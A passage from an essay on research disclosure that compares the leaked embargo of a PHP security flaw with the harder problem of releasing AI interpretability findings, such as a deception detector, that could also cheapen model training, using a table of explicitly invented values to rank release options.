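- The software company Chainguard released a fixed version more than six hours before the agreed time.

The consultant behind one of the first posts did not knowingly break an embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant says a contact, who had heard it from somebody else, told them there was no embargo. The condition had been lost as people passed on the news. Someone may also have known about the flaw much earlier. According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October but could not tell how the attacker had learned about the flaw.

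Security researchers use the Traffic Light Protocol, which dates from 1999, to mark who may see sensitive information. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the protocol isn't legally binding and works only because people want it to, which makes it close to the honour-based confidentiality that Bushnaq proposed. Security researchers have had over 25 years to practise, and this secret still got out before the fix was ready. But it stayed out of public view for ten weeks, which was long enough to write the fix.

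The damage was smaller than many people feared. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit on real servers, so the mild outcome doesn't show that the leak was harmless. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and that more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix in November.

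### Why a capability advance is different

Researchers who find a security flaw can delay announcing it until the maker fixes it. There is no equivalent fix for a cheaper training method. Delaying its publication can give people time to prepare, but the method will be just as powerful when it is published.

Security researchers also know whom to tell first. The people who maintain PHP, for example, can repair it and have no reason to attack their own users. A safety researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models has no equivalent group to contact, because the companies best able to prepare for the more capable models are also the most likely to build them.

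A capability advance is also harder to keep secret than a software flaw. Using a flaw to break into a server is a crime, while using a better training method is legal and may be worth billions of dollars. The PHP embargo had to last ten weeks, but a capability advance might have to stay private for years while researchers change jobs. If people broke the PHP embargo by accident, a longer embargo with a large reward for breaking it should be even less reliable.

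But one lesson from computer security does carry over. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to learn what was wrong with it. Releasing a tool while keeping its theory secret may expose the theory in the same way.

### One result, several ways to release it

Imagine that an interpretability team works out how a transformer stores superposed features and uses this theory to build a detector that recognises when a model is planning to deceive someone. The team also notices that the theory would make training much cheaper. If the team keeps the work secret, companies will find the cheaper method in two years, and safety researchers will have the detector in three.

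The table uses invented numbers and assumes at first that nothing leaks. It counts a year of earlier safety use as 1 unit of good and a year of earlier capability use as 1.5 units of harm, after allowing for claw-back. Members of a trusted group do 40 percent of the relevant safety work. Announcing the discovery without the method would help both sides find the method a year sooner. The detector without the theory would provide 80 percent of the safety benefit.

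| Option | Safety gain, in years | Capability gain, in years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish everything now | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Announce the discovery only | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Publish everything after two years | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share it with the group only | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Share it with the group, publish after two years | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Publish the detector without the theory | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

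Full publication and full secrecy are equally good here, and most of the options between them are better. The announcement is worse because it prompts a search that the companies finish first.

Leaks change the ranking. Suppose the team shares everything with the group, and after a year a member quietly tells the one company that accounts for nearly all the danger. That company gets the cheaper method a year early, which lowers the value of sharing now and publishing later from 1.8 to 0.3. If the group learns of the leak and publishes immediately, safety researchers outside the group also gain a year, and the value rises to 0.9. PHP's maintainers had planned for a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that they reserved the right to release the fix early if details became public or attacks began.

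The detector carries a different risk, which is that engineers might work out the theory by studying it. If this gave companies the cheaper method a year early, the value of publishing the detector would fall from 2.4 to 0.9. Assuming the group is certain not to leak, publishing the detector is still better than the group plan if the chance of this happening is below 40 percent. A public detector would also get more criticism, and outsiders might discover that it fails on models the team never tried.

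The team can no longer follow Casper's advice to choose another project, but it can improve the detector without developing the cheaper training method. Before releasing anything, the team could give the detector to two trusted colleagues who know how to build efficient models and ask them to reconstruct the theory. If they succeed within a week, a company probably could too, and the team should keep the detector inside the group for now.
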